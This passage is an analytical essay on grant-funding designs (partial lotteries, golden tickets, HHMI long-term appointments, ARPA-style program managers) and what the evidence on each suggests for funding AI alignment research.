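A ranking can also be unstable, meaning that other equally qualified reviewers would have produced a different one. Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated how often this happens using the scores that Australian panels gave to 2,705 applications, 620 of which were funded. They used a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new set of scores at random from those the reviewers gave and ranks the proposals again. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% missed out on funding in some of the redraws. About 9% of all the applications, roughly 250, were funded every time.

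The 59% includes grants that lost in only one redraw as well as grants that lost in half of them, so it sounds worse than it is. Still, only about 250 of the winners won in every redraw, and whether the other 370 were funded depended partly on who was on the panel. An older analysis of a different competition found that even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

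Meetings don't seem to fix this. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores from before the meeting. In panels modeled on the NIH's, discussion made members agree more with each other and less with other panels. Extra reviewers help up to a point. Across 280 applications, the average score of several reviewers predicted the funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did (areas under the curve of 0.75 and 0.62), with no material gain beyond four reviewers. That study didn't test whether the scores predicted which research succeeds.

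Applicants do most of the work in competitive grant funding. Schweiger and colleagues cite estimates that writing a proposal takes 25 to 50 days. That amounts to 100 person-days per funded project if proposals take 25 days and 25% succeed, or 500 if they take 50 days and 10% succeed. An Australian study attributed 85% of the total cost of competition to applicants and 10% to reviewing. In some economic models, lotteries reduce the effort spent on proposals because polishing one that is already good enough no longer improves its chances.

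### Bias against novel work

Averaging reviewers' scores may bias funding against novel ideas as well as add noise. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas seldom get high marks from every reviewer, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to pass them over. A systematic review of 105 studies, which Wang cites, concluded that bias against innovative work was the clearest documented effect of grant peer review. At the European Research Council, panels favored applicants with conventional records over those with a history of high-risk research. According to Schweiger and colleagues, most of that bias entered at the first stage, when panel members had only a short project description and a CV.

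The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of novelty. In an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers, scores varied more for mock reviews that described riskier projects. Across 49 journals, though, reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

A lottery can remove only part of the bias toward conventional proposals, because reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw. The European evidence suggests that unusual applicants do worst in quick early screening.

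### How a partial lottery works

In the simplest design, the funder

1. sets a minimum standard of quality,
2. asks reviewers to check each proposal against it and rejects those that fall short,
3. draws the winners at random from the rest, giving each the same chance.

If 100 people apply, 60 pass and the budget covers 15 grants, each of the 60 has a 25% chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using this kind of lottery in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, have since adopted versions of it.

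The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the draw more sparingly, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) explain in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. A statistical model turns the reviewers' scores into a best guess of each proposal's quality and a range around that guess. If the budget covers k grants, the k-th highest best guess is the provisional funding line. Proposals whose whole range is above the line are funded, and those whose whole range is below it are rejected. The rest enter a draw for the remaining money. Suppose the budget covers 20 grants, 12 proposals are clearly above the line and 28 have ranges that include it. Each of the 28 then has a (20 − 12)/28, or 29%, chance of funding.

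Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favored the draw by about two to one. Scientists in general dislike a pure lottery but accept one that follows peer review.

### What the trials measured

Because a lottery chose the winners from the shortlisted New Zealand applicants, comparing winners with losers avoids the selection bias that troubles most studies of funding. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Funded researchers published papers at 0.95 times the rate of unfunded ones, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model) of 0.67 to 1.39. They drew citations at 1.06 times the rate of unfunded researchers (0.79 to 1.43).

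The trial had so few people that its results are consistent with grants doing anything from cutting output by a third to raising it by more than a third. The 17% gain that Bajgar and Karapetyan measured is well within that range. The Norwegian gain of about five papers on top of nine is outside it, although the countries and time spans differ. Money from other funders may also have hidden part of the effect.

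This trial is evidence about the effect of funding, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about lotteries. Everyone in it had passed the same review and entered the same draw, and the only difference was who received money. To compare a lottery with a panel, a funder would have to choose some grants by lot and others by panel from the same pool of applicants, then compare the results.

The British Academy's trial has produced more evidence about who applies for grants. Since 2022 the Academy has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery among applications that its Fellows judge good enough, and around 60% of applicants pass. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, from roughly 600 a round to over 1,100 in the latest round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British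 heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award winners. Some universities that the Academy had rarely or never funded also won grants.

A rise like that could have causes other than the lottery, such as tighter budgets elsewhere. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) therefore compared the rise with the change in applications for two British Academy fellowships over the same period and counted only the difference. It attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. Numbers rose in every demographic group examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

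The British Academy's percentages suggest that the diversity came from the applicants, not the draw. Asian researchers' share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced, though the figures are rounded and the gap may have changed slightly. A random draw can't produce a consistent gap like that, so the possible causes are chance and the quality screen. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it does not yet know what research they led to.

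Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, explain that nobody has run a decisive trial of how lotteries affect what research achieves because a funding call makes too few awards. They imagine a call with 100 applications, three investigators on each, four reviews per application and a 10% success rate. A trial of who applies would have 300 people to study and a trial of reviewers' workload would have 400 reviews, but a trial of what the research achieves would have only ten awards.

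Ten is far too few. The usual formula for the number of awards each method would need, for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

where d is the difference between the methods in standard deviations. For a small difference, d = 0.2, n comes to about 525. The trial would need 1,050 awards in all, or 105 such calls. Measuring breakthroughs would take more again, since they are rare and slow to show. Stafford and colleagues conclude that for many outcomes a randomized trial would be less practical and more expensive than it first appears.

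### Golden tickets

Some funders want to protect unusual ideas without using a lottery. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and each reviewer gets only one. Panel members can therefore decide a few grants independently. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a new Office of Metascience in September 2026, and the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes golden-ticket trials. Program directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, choose projects without a panel. They tend to pick proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant drop in short-term performance.

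Golden tickets could have applied to many proposals in one Swiss call, where 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted to put them above the funding line. Since no one had measured what golden tickets achieve, Wang simulated them with scientific papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 and worked out which ones several rules would have rescued if the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. Wang then measured each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years.

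To imitate a golden ticket, Wang ranked the papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper therefore ranked high if one reviewer liked it much more than the others did.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
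| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer (golden ticket) | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Picking by average score beat the golden-ticket rule by 7.75 points. With a 10% budget, the golden ticket did about as well as picking at random, and the data ruled out a difference of five points or more in either direction. This did not hold for a 5% budget. Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same average score, where only one had a reviewer who scored it at an acceptable level. Across 698 pairs, having such a reviewer made almost no difference (0.17 points, interval −2.60 to 2.76).

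This result has several limitations as evidence against golden tickets. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Nobody in the data was using a ticket, and a reviewer with one chance to overrule colleagues might save it for a case where they know something their score doesn't convey. The biggest limitation is that the ranking uses average citations. Funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs, and a rule that found more breakthroughs and more failures could have the same average.

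The top row of the table matters more for lotteries because it shows that even among rejected papers, reviewers' average scores beat chance by a clear margin. A funder that drew lots among all its proposals would discard the information in reviewers' scores. A partial lottery should lose less, since reviewers screen out the weak proposals first. Paper reviewers judge finished work, though, which is probably easier than predicting how a project will turn out.

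### Randomizing only where scores cannot separate proposals

Lottery designers have been trying to keep the information in reviewers' scores by using chance only for near-ties. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who trusts a complete statistical model of its reviewers never needs to randomize. A lottery's expected result is an average over the choices it might make, so the funder would do at least as well by making the best of those choices directly.

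This changes if the funder has no model it trusts, which is the normal situation because reviewers use scoring scales differently and no one observes a proposal's true quality. For this case, Goldberg and colleagues give each proposal a range, which can be as simple as its lowest score to its highest, and treat two proposals as indistinguishable if their ranges overlap. With one grant and two such proposals, tossing a coin gives the funder an even chance of funding the better one, whichever that is, while picking one outright could leave it with no chance.

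Their method, MERIT, extends this to thousands of proposals. It sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded, assuming the least favorable true order that the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher, which simple threshold lotteries can do. In simulations built from real reviews, MERIT matched existing methods on average and did considerably better in the worst case.

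Another flaw of lotteries with sharp boundaries is that a small change in one score can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding, although lotteries are supposed to make such differences matter less. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), the same researchers give an example in which eight proposals compete for two grants. The strongest wins outright and the next two draw lots for the remaining grant. If one reviewer gives the fourth-ranked proposal one more point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to one in three. In review data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, changing one score by one point could move a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

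Their remedy, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of funding rise in a straight line with the score:

p = w × score + b, cut off at 0 and 1

Here w is a slope that the funder chooses, and b is set so that the chances add up to the number of grants. Take four proposals with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, two grants and a slope of 2. Then b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7 and its chance rises from 20% to 30%, while the third proposal's falls from 80% to 70%. With a flatter slope, any one reviewer has less influence, but more low-scoring work gets funded.

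### Judging alignment proposals

Citation records can't show how well reviewers judge alignment proposals, for the reasons in the opening section, but there is now some evidence on how well reviewers agree. To test whether AI models could judge safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) first collected human researchers' judgments in *TASTE*. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each set of three. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

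Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, as researchers agreed with those in the other pair 49% of the time afterward. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher also reported strong confidence, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

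The 77% is therefore a figure for easy cases. It also measures agreement and not correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to each person being right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to about 87%. Reviewers can therefore have useful judgment even when their agreement is low, particularly if a funder averages several of their ratings. But 53% is also within sampling error of 50%, which would mean no judgment at all. Researchers who share mistaken assumptions would also agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

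A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Real grantmakers usually take longer and can question the applicant. The proposals had also been through several rounds of automated filtering, so they were probably closer in quality than a real set of applications. But that makes the result more relevant to a lottery, since the draw is among proposals that have already passed a screen.

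Baig and colleagues classified the recorded discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, which more time would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what made a proposal valuable. More careful reading would not settle most of the disagreements in these last two groups. If a few grantmakers decide, the field funds their side of each dispute, whereas a lottery would fund some work on both sides.

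AI reviewers do not yet pick projects reliably. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. *Beyond Better Ideas* similarly concludes that, for research proposals in general, AI judges may reproduce average human scores without consistently telling stronger proposals from weaker ones. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose and rank experiments in language processing, then had other AI systems carry out the experiments and judge the results. The models' top choices beat random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first.

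This evidence supports a lottery for alignment funding in which the funder pays for proposals that several reviewers are confident are strong after discussing them, rejects those they are confident are weak, and draws lots among the rest. Judging by the figures in *TASTE*, most proposals would go into the lottery. A lottery among all proposals above a low bar would discard the judgments on which researchers agree.

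A lottery would suit a funder with a fixed budget and many comparable applications for modest grants. It makes no sense for a decision like the $160 million for Resolution, where the only question is whether to fund a single candidate. It also doesn't help a funder that can already afford everything above its bar. At a funder as short of staff as Coefficient Giving, a lottery would shorten the arguments over proposals near the funding line, but staff would still have to screen the applications. The British Academy's lottery attracted 70% more applicants. If an alignment lottery had a similar effect, the same few grantmakers would have to screen the extra proposals.

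## Long appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

If reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, a funder can choose people instead and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit, does this for biomedical research. It employs more than 250 scientists as "investigators", who stay at their universities while HHMI pays their salaries and laboratory budgets for years at a time. The funding is concentrated but unsteered. People who want science agencies to "fund people, not projects" often point to HHMI, and their main evidence is one study of its investigators.

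### HHMI's terms and the NIH's

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with scientists who relied on NIH grants, mostly R01s. The terms differed in more than length:

| | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years at first | Three to five years |
| Use of the money | Whatever the scientist decides to study | The project in the proposal |
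| Evidence at renewal | Five papers, a short plan and a talk to a panel | A full account of the team's results, plus a detailed proposal |
| After a failed review | Two more years of support | Funding ends |

In the five years after appointment, the median investigator published 25 papers. HHMI's reviewers saw only five of them, so investigators had little reason to publish just to raise their paper count. The first review was also lenient, ending 15.5% of appointments, while the second ended 28% of those that remained. Scientists with more papers and more highly cited papers were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

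HHMI now appoints investigators for seven-year terms, which it can renew indefinitely. Each term comes with about $11 million in support, according to Montanari (2024), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, an investigator who fails a review keeps a full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. An investigator who has passed two reviews can ask for up to five final years instead of a third review.

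José Luis Ricón, who reviewed the study on Nintil, thinks it overstates how much longer Hughes appointments are than R01 grants. Azoulay and colleagues described a typical R01 as lasting three years, but they had pooled grants going back decades, and fewer than 10% of more recent R01s were that short. Hughes investigators still have more freedom to change projects and more protection after failure.

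### Why tolerating failure could encourage exploration

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put most of his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had good evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He said the NIH would have ended his funding if the results had come too late.

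Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, built a model of this problem. A researcher works for two periods and in each one chooses between a conventional method and a new one. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method seems worse at first, with an expected probability q that is below p. But if it succeeds once, the researcher revises that estimate up to s, which is above p. The researcher can try the new method and return to the old one if it fails. That plan produces at least as many expected successes as using the conventional method twice if

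q + qs + (1 − q)p ≥ 2p, or equivalently q ≥ p / (1 + s − p)

If p is 0.5 and s is 0.75, the threshold is 0.4. A method with a 40% chance of working the first time is therefore worth trying instead of one with a 50% chance, because a success reveals a better method to use in the second period.

Researchers who bore all the costs and kept all the gains would make this choice without encouragement. A funder has to encourage it without seeing which method a researcher is using. When q = 0.4, a researcher who tries the new method succeeds in the first period 40% of the time, compared with 50% for one who plays safe, so rewarding early success encourages researchers to play safe. Two successes in a row are more likely with the new method (0.4 × 0.75 = 30%) than with the old one (25%). Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for early success alone and rewards success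 in the second period. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because failing is then better evidence that the researcher tried something new.

The funder also has to commit in advance, because it may want to stop paying after an early failure, and a researcher who expects that will avoid risks from the start. Manso proved that a series of short contracts can motivate conventional work as cheaply as a long one, but cannot do the same for exploration. He did not conclude that funders should never end support, because the threat of losing it deters both slacking and exploring, and either effect can be larger.

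Azoulay and colleagues extended the model to cover funding people rather than projects. Suppose a project grant ties the researcher to one method for both periods. The new method then gives 0.8 expected successes, compared with 1.0 for the conventional one. A researcher who can switch back after a failure expects 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0 successes, the same as with the conventional method. Real project grants are less restrictive. Capecchi ignored his reviewers and kept his funding, and Ricón notes that scientists routinely spend part of a grant on other work.

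Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants who were paid for later success and not penalized for early failure explored more and were more likely to find a new and better strategy.

### What happened to the 73 investigators

To see whether the same thing happened in science, Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared the investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Those prizes were small, and the winners still needed NIH grants.

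The investigators were stronger than the prize winners before HHMI appointed them, and the researchers tried to correct for this with propensity weighting. They used publications, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory to estimate each scientist's probability P of appointment. They then weighted each prize winner in proportion to P/(1 − P), so someone with a 50% probability counted four times as much as someone with a 20% probability. They also dropped four investigators with no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners who had little chance of appointment.

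The other step was difference-in-differences. They measured how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date, then subtracted the weighted change among prize winners from the change among investigators. This removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent between the two groups, but not the effect of a difference in how fast they were improving.

By this method, appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the top 5% most cited by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 96%. Investigators also changed their topics more, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and investigators began to publish more only after four or five.

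Azoulay and colleagues also counted "flops", papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment date. Investigators had 35% more flops. The researchers stressed this result because a program that merely picked stars should not produce more failures. But scientists who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. The flop estimates use weighting without difference-in-differences, and the same method shows a rise of about 25% in total papers. Investigators therefore had only 4% to 9% more flops per paper, which is well within the margin of error.

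### Whether HHMI caused the difference

Ricón's main objection is that HHMI may have picked better scientists. Before appointment, the average investigator already had 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the average prize winner. HHMI's panel also read the candidates' work and judged their plans. The statistical model did not capture those judgments, and it explained only about 16% of the variation in who got appointed. Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers by past returns. Some prize winners with records as good as an investigator's had probably been lucky, and their results would later fall back toward average. The investigators would then seem to improve by comparison, even if HHMI had no effect.

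The estimated effect depends heavily on weighting. Difference-in-differences gives a rise in top-1% papers of a little over 40% without weighting and 96% with it. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the larger figure because investigators had been unusually productive just before appointment, which makes a plain before-and-after comparison unreliable. If Ricón is right about lucky prize winners, the weighting introduces its own bias. The smaller estimate is safer for planning, though it could still be too high.

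Azoulay and colleagues respond to the worry about selection by noting that similar panels chose both groups, and that the two groups studied equally novel topics before the HHMI appointments. Universities nominated candidates at the time, so adventurous scientists could not nominate themselves. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could choose nominees to match.

HHMI also gave its investigators more money, so the study cannot separate the effect of money from that of patience. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They argue that truly creative ideas may be scarce however much funders spend, and that extra money would not explain why investigators changed topics. An evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of flexible funding, found a similar trade-off. According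 to Ricón, the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations. But experts rated the Pioneers' best papers far above those of similar R01 holders, and only somewhat below those of HHMI investigators. Five years may therefore be enough to get most of the benefit, unless the ratings reflect how the scientists were selected.

Prestige seems less important. If the HHMI name attracted citations by itself, papers that investigators had written before their appointment should also have gained citations. A separate study by Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found only a small gain.

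Even if the program works, it might not work for many more scientists. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that HHMI's detailed reviews take up a lot of leading researchers' time. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* describes a competition with nearly 1,000 eligible scientists. Montanari counted 22 investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, and quotes a neuroscientist outside the program who says that most of the researchers it appoints trained in an HHMI laboratory. Scientists with such similar backgrounds can make correlated bets even when the program gives them complete freedom.

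### How the NIH treats a change of direction

Newer evidence supports part of the argument for patience. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45%. They measured changes of direction by counting the pairs of subject keywords on each grant's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years. The tenth of grants that moved furthest from earlier work had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points lower than the tenth that moved least, after adjusting for the scientist, institution and grant. The gap was about as large when the NIH had funded a proposal that described the change.

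Grants were also less likely to be renewed if their papers had very uneven citations (9.5 points), scored high on the disruption index (11.1) or covered topics that other grantees avoided (4.0). The index has the flaws that Huang and Xie described, but the other measures don't depend on it. Topics that were new to the whole of biomedicine improved the odds of renewal, so the NIH did not penalize novelty in general.

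These are associations, and some scientists may have chosen not to apply for renewal. A change of direction can also be a mistake, and scientists whose grants the NIH renewed after a change of direction published less in the next cycle. But the riskier renewed grants generally led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that the NIH held risky work to too high a standard. Doing the same in alignment would be harmful, because a new generation of AI models can make a research plan obsolete before the grant runs out.

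Longer grants may not be enough to change what researchers do. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics in a national survey hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors slightly more willing to take risks but had no such effect on anyone else. Respondents would give up very little money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners behave. Alignment researchers at nonprofits don't have tenure, so a longer grant without job security may do little for them. HHMI's two years of support after a failed review are closer to job security. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed randomized trials at the NIH to test ways of reducing the penalty for risk.

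### Patience when the deadline may come first

Manso noted that exploring pays better when more periods remain, because a researcher can use a discovery for longer. Suppose T periods remain and the researcher tries the new method once, keeping it only if it succeeds. His condition becomes

q ≥ p / (1 + (T − 1)(s − p))

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.75 as before, the new method is worth trying if its chance of working the first time is at least 20% with seven periods remaining, 40% with two and 50% with one. Methods that are unlikely to work are therefore less often worth trying as a deadline approaches.

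HHMI's investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. If alignment researchers took as long, appointments that began now would start to show an advantage around 2031. That would be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, there would be time for a first appointment and probably a renewal. However, a "period" in Manso's model is the time it takes to learn whether an idea works, which can be years in mouse genetics and weeks for someone testing a training method on a small AI model. So a two-year alignment grant might give a researcher more chances to fail and recover than a five-year appointment in biology.

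Long commitments also use up money that could pay for work now. Before 2025 the NIH usually paid for multiyear grants one year at a time. It then had to pay for more of them up front, and the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885 in a year, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders said the new policy was probably one reason fewer early-career researchers got grants. Myers and Tham also found that longer grants made researchers care slightly less about speed, which is a drawback if time is short.

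A funder worried about a near deadline could still copy the parts of HHMI's offer that don't depend on long appointments. Even with two-year awards, it could let researchers change projects without permission, judge them on a few results of their choosing, and promise several months of salary to anyone whose grant it doesn't renew.

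## Mission agencies from DARPA to ARIA

HHMI picks scientists and leaves them free to choose their projects. A mission agency gives that freedom to a staff member, who chooses a technical goal and pays other people to reach it. The model comes from DARPA. The US Defense Department founded it as ARPA in 1958 to avoid another surprise like the Soviet launch of Sputnik the year before. By 2018 DARPA was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 program managers.

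The US government has since copied the model for homeland security, intelligence and energy, with mixed results. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the homeland security version had a budget of $38 million in 2007, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion, and its parent department mostly kept it to conventional projects of moderate risk. The energy version, ARPA-E, has its own budget and a director who reports directly to the energy secretary, and it is exempt from civil service hiring rules. It has let researchers study its records, so most measurements of the model come from it.

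### How an ARPA program works

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe the features that DARPA and ARPA-E share. At ARPA-E, a program runs like this:

1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer from a university, company or laboratory as a program director, for a term of three years.
2. The program director looks for a useful technology that others are neglecting, consults researchers and industry, and pitches a program to the agency's leaders. This can take up to 18 months.
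3. The agency issues a call for proposals, usually with a numerical target.
4. Applicants send short concept papers, and the agency invites some of them to submit full proposals. The program director reads these, along with outside reviews and the applicants' replies, and recommends which to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees.
5. The program director agrees milestones with each team, checks progress every quarter, and can change a project's budget or recommend ending it.

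For example, ARPA-E's 2010 program on batteries for electric cars set a target of no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour for battery systems, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E had $35 million for the program and funded ten teams. Some worked on new electrode materials, some on manufacturing, and some on batteries without lithium.

An ARPA program therefore sets one goal centrally and funds several teams to pursue it. The agency steers the research heavily and makes mid-sized awards, which averaged $2.4 million in the ARPA-E projects that researchers have studied. One program director makes the main decisions in each program, but the agency has about 15 directors at a time, each with a different program. Funding ten teams with different methods protects the program if one method fails, but not if the goal itself is wrong, because all ten projects then share the same mistake.

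Manso's theory predicts that milestones and the threat of cancellation will discourage researchers from trying new methods. Azoulay and colleagues accept that researchers have less room to explore, but argue that the program director explores instead, by picking the goal and backing several risky routes to it. They also suspect, though no one has tested it, that the parts of the model work best together, so a director who can choose risky projects but can't intervene when they go wrong may do worse than an ordinary panel.

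Much depends on the program director's judgment, and it is hard to hold the director to account. A program can fail without affecting where its director works next. If designing the program takes the full 18 months and its projects then run for three years, they finish a year and a half after the director's term was due to end.

### Which problems suit the model

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the model. The research needs a mission with measurable goals, the technology should be young, and something should be stopping the private sector from developing it.

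Alignment has a clear mission, to make AI systems do what people intend, but progress toward it is hard to measure. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the ARPA model would suit the US BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, for a similar reason, since no one can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. Some narrower alignment goals can be measured, such as whether an interpretability tool finds a flaw that testers planted in a model, or how often a safeguard stops a model that is trying to get around it. But a method that meets its target on today's models may fail on more capable ones, whereas a battery that meets a cost target will continue to meet it.

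Azoulay and colleagues consider a technology young if it is near the start of an S-curve. Its performance improves slowly at first as people put in effort, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. Interpretability and AI control probably qualify. Refining the training methods that companies already use in their products probably doesn't, and companies have good reasons to pay for that themselves.

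The third condition concerns what economists call frictions. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and compete with established suppliers from the first day. Defense research produces security for everyone, so no single firm can capture its full value. Some alignment research has the same problem, since protection against a rare catastrophe benefits people who never paid for it. A method developed outside the AI companies also does little good until they adopt it. Mission agencies have struggled with getting their technologies adopted, and the National Academies committee told ARPA-E to rethink its program for bringing technologies to market.

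The model therefore seems to suit parts of alignment where people can agree on a test, such as control, verification and some interpretability. It suits conceptual work much less, because a program director cannot set milestones for a question no one has yet formulated. Azoulay and colleagues see mission agencies as a supplement to funders like HHMI.

### Which projects ARPA-E chose

ARPA-E collects outside reviews but does not have to follow them, so researchers can compare its choices with those a panel would have made. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained the agency's records on 1,216 full proposals submitted to its targeted programs between 2009 and 2015. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and the agency selected 31% of them.

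Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each program by average score and called a funded project "promoted" if it ranked too low to be chosen by score alone. In a program that funded nine projects, that meant any funded project outside the top nine. Of 165 projects that ended by 2015, 55% were promoted. The share would have been closer to 69%, the rejection rate, if program directors had ignored the scores completely. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 points if the agency had followed the ranking.

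Among proposals with the same average score, program directors favored those on which reviewers disagreed. Having one enthusiastic reviewer seemed to matter more than avoiding a hostile one. An extra point on a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on its lowest score raised it by only 3, which was not statistically significant. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer significant, but the preference for a high top score got stronger. Golden tickets are also meant to protect proposals that one reviewer loves and others dislike.

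Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also more likely to be selected than their scores would suggest. If one reviewer in three used the word, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But Goldstein and Kearney checked 15 words, so one could stand out by luck.

The promoted projects seemed to do as well as the others. About 75% of all the projects produced at least one paper, patent application or sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. After adjusting for the program, the type of organization and the size of the award, promoted projects were 4 percentage points more likely to do so, but the margin of error is wide, from about 10 points less likely to 18 points more likely. Promoted projects did worse in two of the fifteen comparisons. Those that qualified because of a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application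 and 11 points less likely to produce any of these outputs, though the latter result was only marginally significant.

The study also can't show what the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have produced. Among funded projects, review scores did not consistently predict results. Program directors may have spotted strengths that the reviewers missed, or the scores may have carried little information, in which case a lottery among the same proposals might have done equally well. The analysis began as consulting work for the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E, and Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies the agency funded. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote the assessment. Outside researchers have done little to check this group's findings.

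### Long-term success and stopping early

Papers and patents within six years are a poor measure of an agency that hopes to transform the energy system over decades. Most of the value may come from a few projects. Suppose that one ARPA-E project in 1,000 will transform an industry. By 2017 the agency had funded more than 400 projects, so the chance that none of them was the special one is

(1 − 0.001)^400 ≈ 0.67

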